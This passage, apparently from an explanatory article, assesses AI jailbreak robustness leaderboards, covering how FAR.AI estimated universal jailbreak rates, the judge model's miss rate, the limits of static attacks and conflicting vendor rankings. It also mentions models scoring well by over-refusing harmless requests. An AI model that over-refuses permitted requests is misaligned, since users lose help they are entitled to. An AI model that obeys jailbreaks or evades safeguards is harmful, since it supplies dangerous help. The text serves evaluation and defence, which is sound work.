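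For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure is a lower bound that depends on how much FAR.AI tested. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the share that work is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker would have to try more than 300 on average. A universal jailbreak for either model might cost $20,000 or $20 million, so the leaderboard can't show which model is more robust.

### How far the leaderboard can be trusted

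FAR.AI's judge used GPT-5.4 Mini to score each output in three ways, and counted it as a successful jailbreak only if it passed all three. Team members labelled 600 outputs to check the judge. After they reviewed the disagreements, the judge matched the human labels on 89.0% of outputs. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the outputs that weren't successful jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were.

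The false alarms hardly matter here, because errors on one output in forty won't add up to 54 successes out of 72. The misses matter much more. If a jailbreak really works on a share α of the requests, and the judge's errors are evenly spread, the expected score is

reported rate = 0.764 × α + 0.023 × (1 − α)

To reach the 75% needed to pass the final round, a jailbreak has to really work on about 98% of the requests. One that worked on 90% would score about 69% and fail. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67% on average. That may help explain why random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four models. It can't be the whole explanation, because ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The one-third estimate also comes from only 60 successful outputs.

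Timm and colleagues say that these misses don't affect the comparison between models. The judge's miss rates for the Grok and Gemini models were indeed similar, at 23.0% and 24.7%. But nobody knows the rate for Claude or GPT, because the 200 labelled outputs from older versions of those models contained no successful jailbreaks. (That is also fairly good evidence that those models do resist this kind of attack.)

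A more serious limitation is that all the attacks were static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack according to the model's answers, because running them on so many combinations and requests would have taken too many resources. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. In this respect the leaderboard is weaker than AutoAttack, which at least searches for a different change for each picture and network. Several defences in the twelve-defence study also had attack success rates near zero until someone attacked them adaptively, so the two zeros in the table may rise under a better attack.

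FAR.AI presents the test as a minimum standard and warns that passing doesn't make a model secure. A failure is much more informative, because it means the model is vulnerable to publicly known techniques that other companies already block. However, the team didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, and it tested only chat models, not agents.

The leaderboard meets some of the demands in Schwinn's paper. An outside organisation tested all the models with the same attacks, requests and scoring, and reported the week of testing. Other researchers would still find it hard to repeat the test, since companies can change their models, and FAR.AI gives its full report only to governments, developers and established security researchers. It has a good reason to withhold working jailbreaks, which people could use to cause harm. Croce and Hein could publish all of AutoAttack because misclassifying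 a test image harms nobody.

### Competing rankings

Other organisations have published rankings since then. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, covers 54 models and gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, reports from November 2026 put this chance at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 attempts at 1.4% each would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this makes its scores harder for outsiders to check.

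A model can do well on these measures by refusing too much. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index meant to prevent this by measuring how well a model both answers harmless requests and refuses harmful ones. The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques.

Rankings can contradict each other when they don't follow common rules. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* place GPT-5.4 among the ten most secure models, while 0DIN's *LLM rankings* list it as the riskiest of 26, after 492 of 1,385 attacks succeeded. The two companies used different attacks at different times, so each may be right about what it measured, but a customer who saw both rankings would learn little about GPT-5.4. The number of attacks also varies within 0DIN's list, from 1,385 for some models to 1,683 for another.

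A success rate also counts every jailbreak equally, however serious it is. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading each jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's capabilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Security teams already grade software flaws in a similar way. These grades would help companies decide which jailbreaks to fix first. However, someone would still have to judge how much a harmful answer helps an attacker, and Schwinn's simpler tasks are designed to avoid that kind of judgement.
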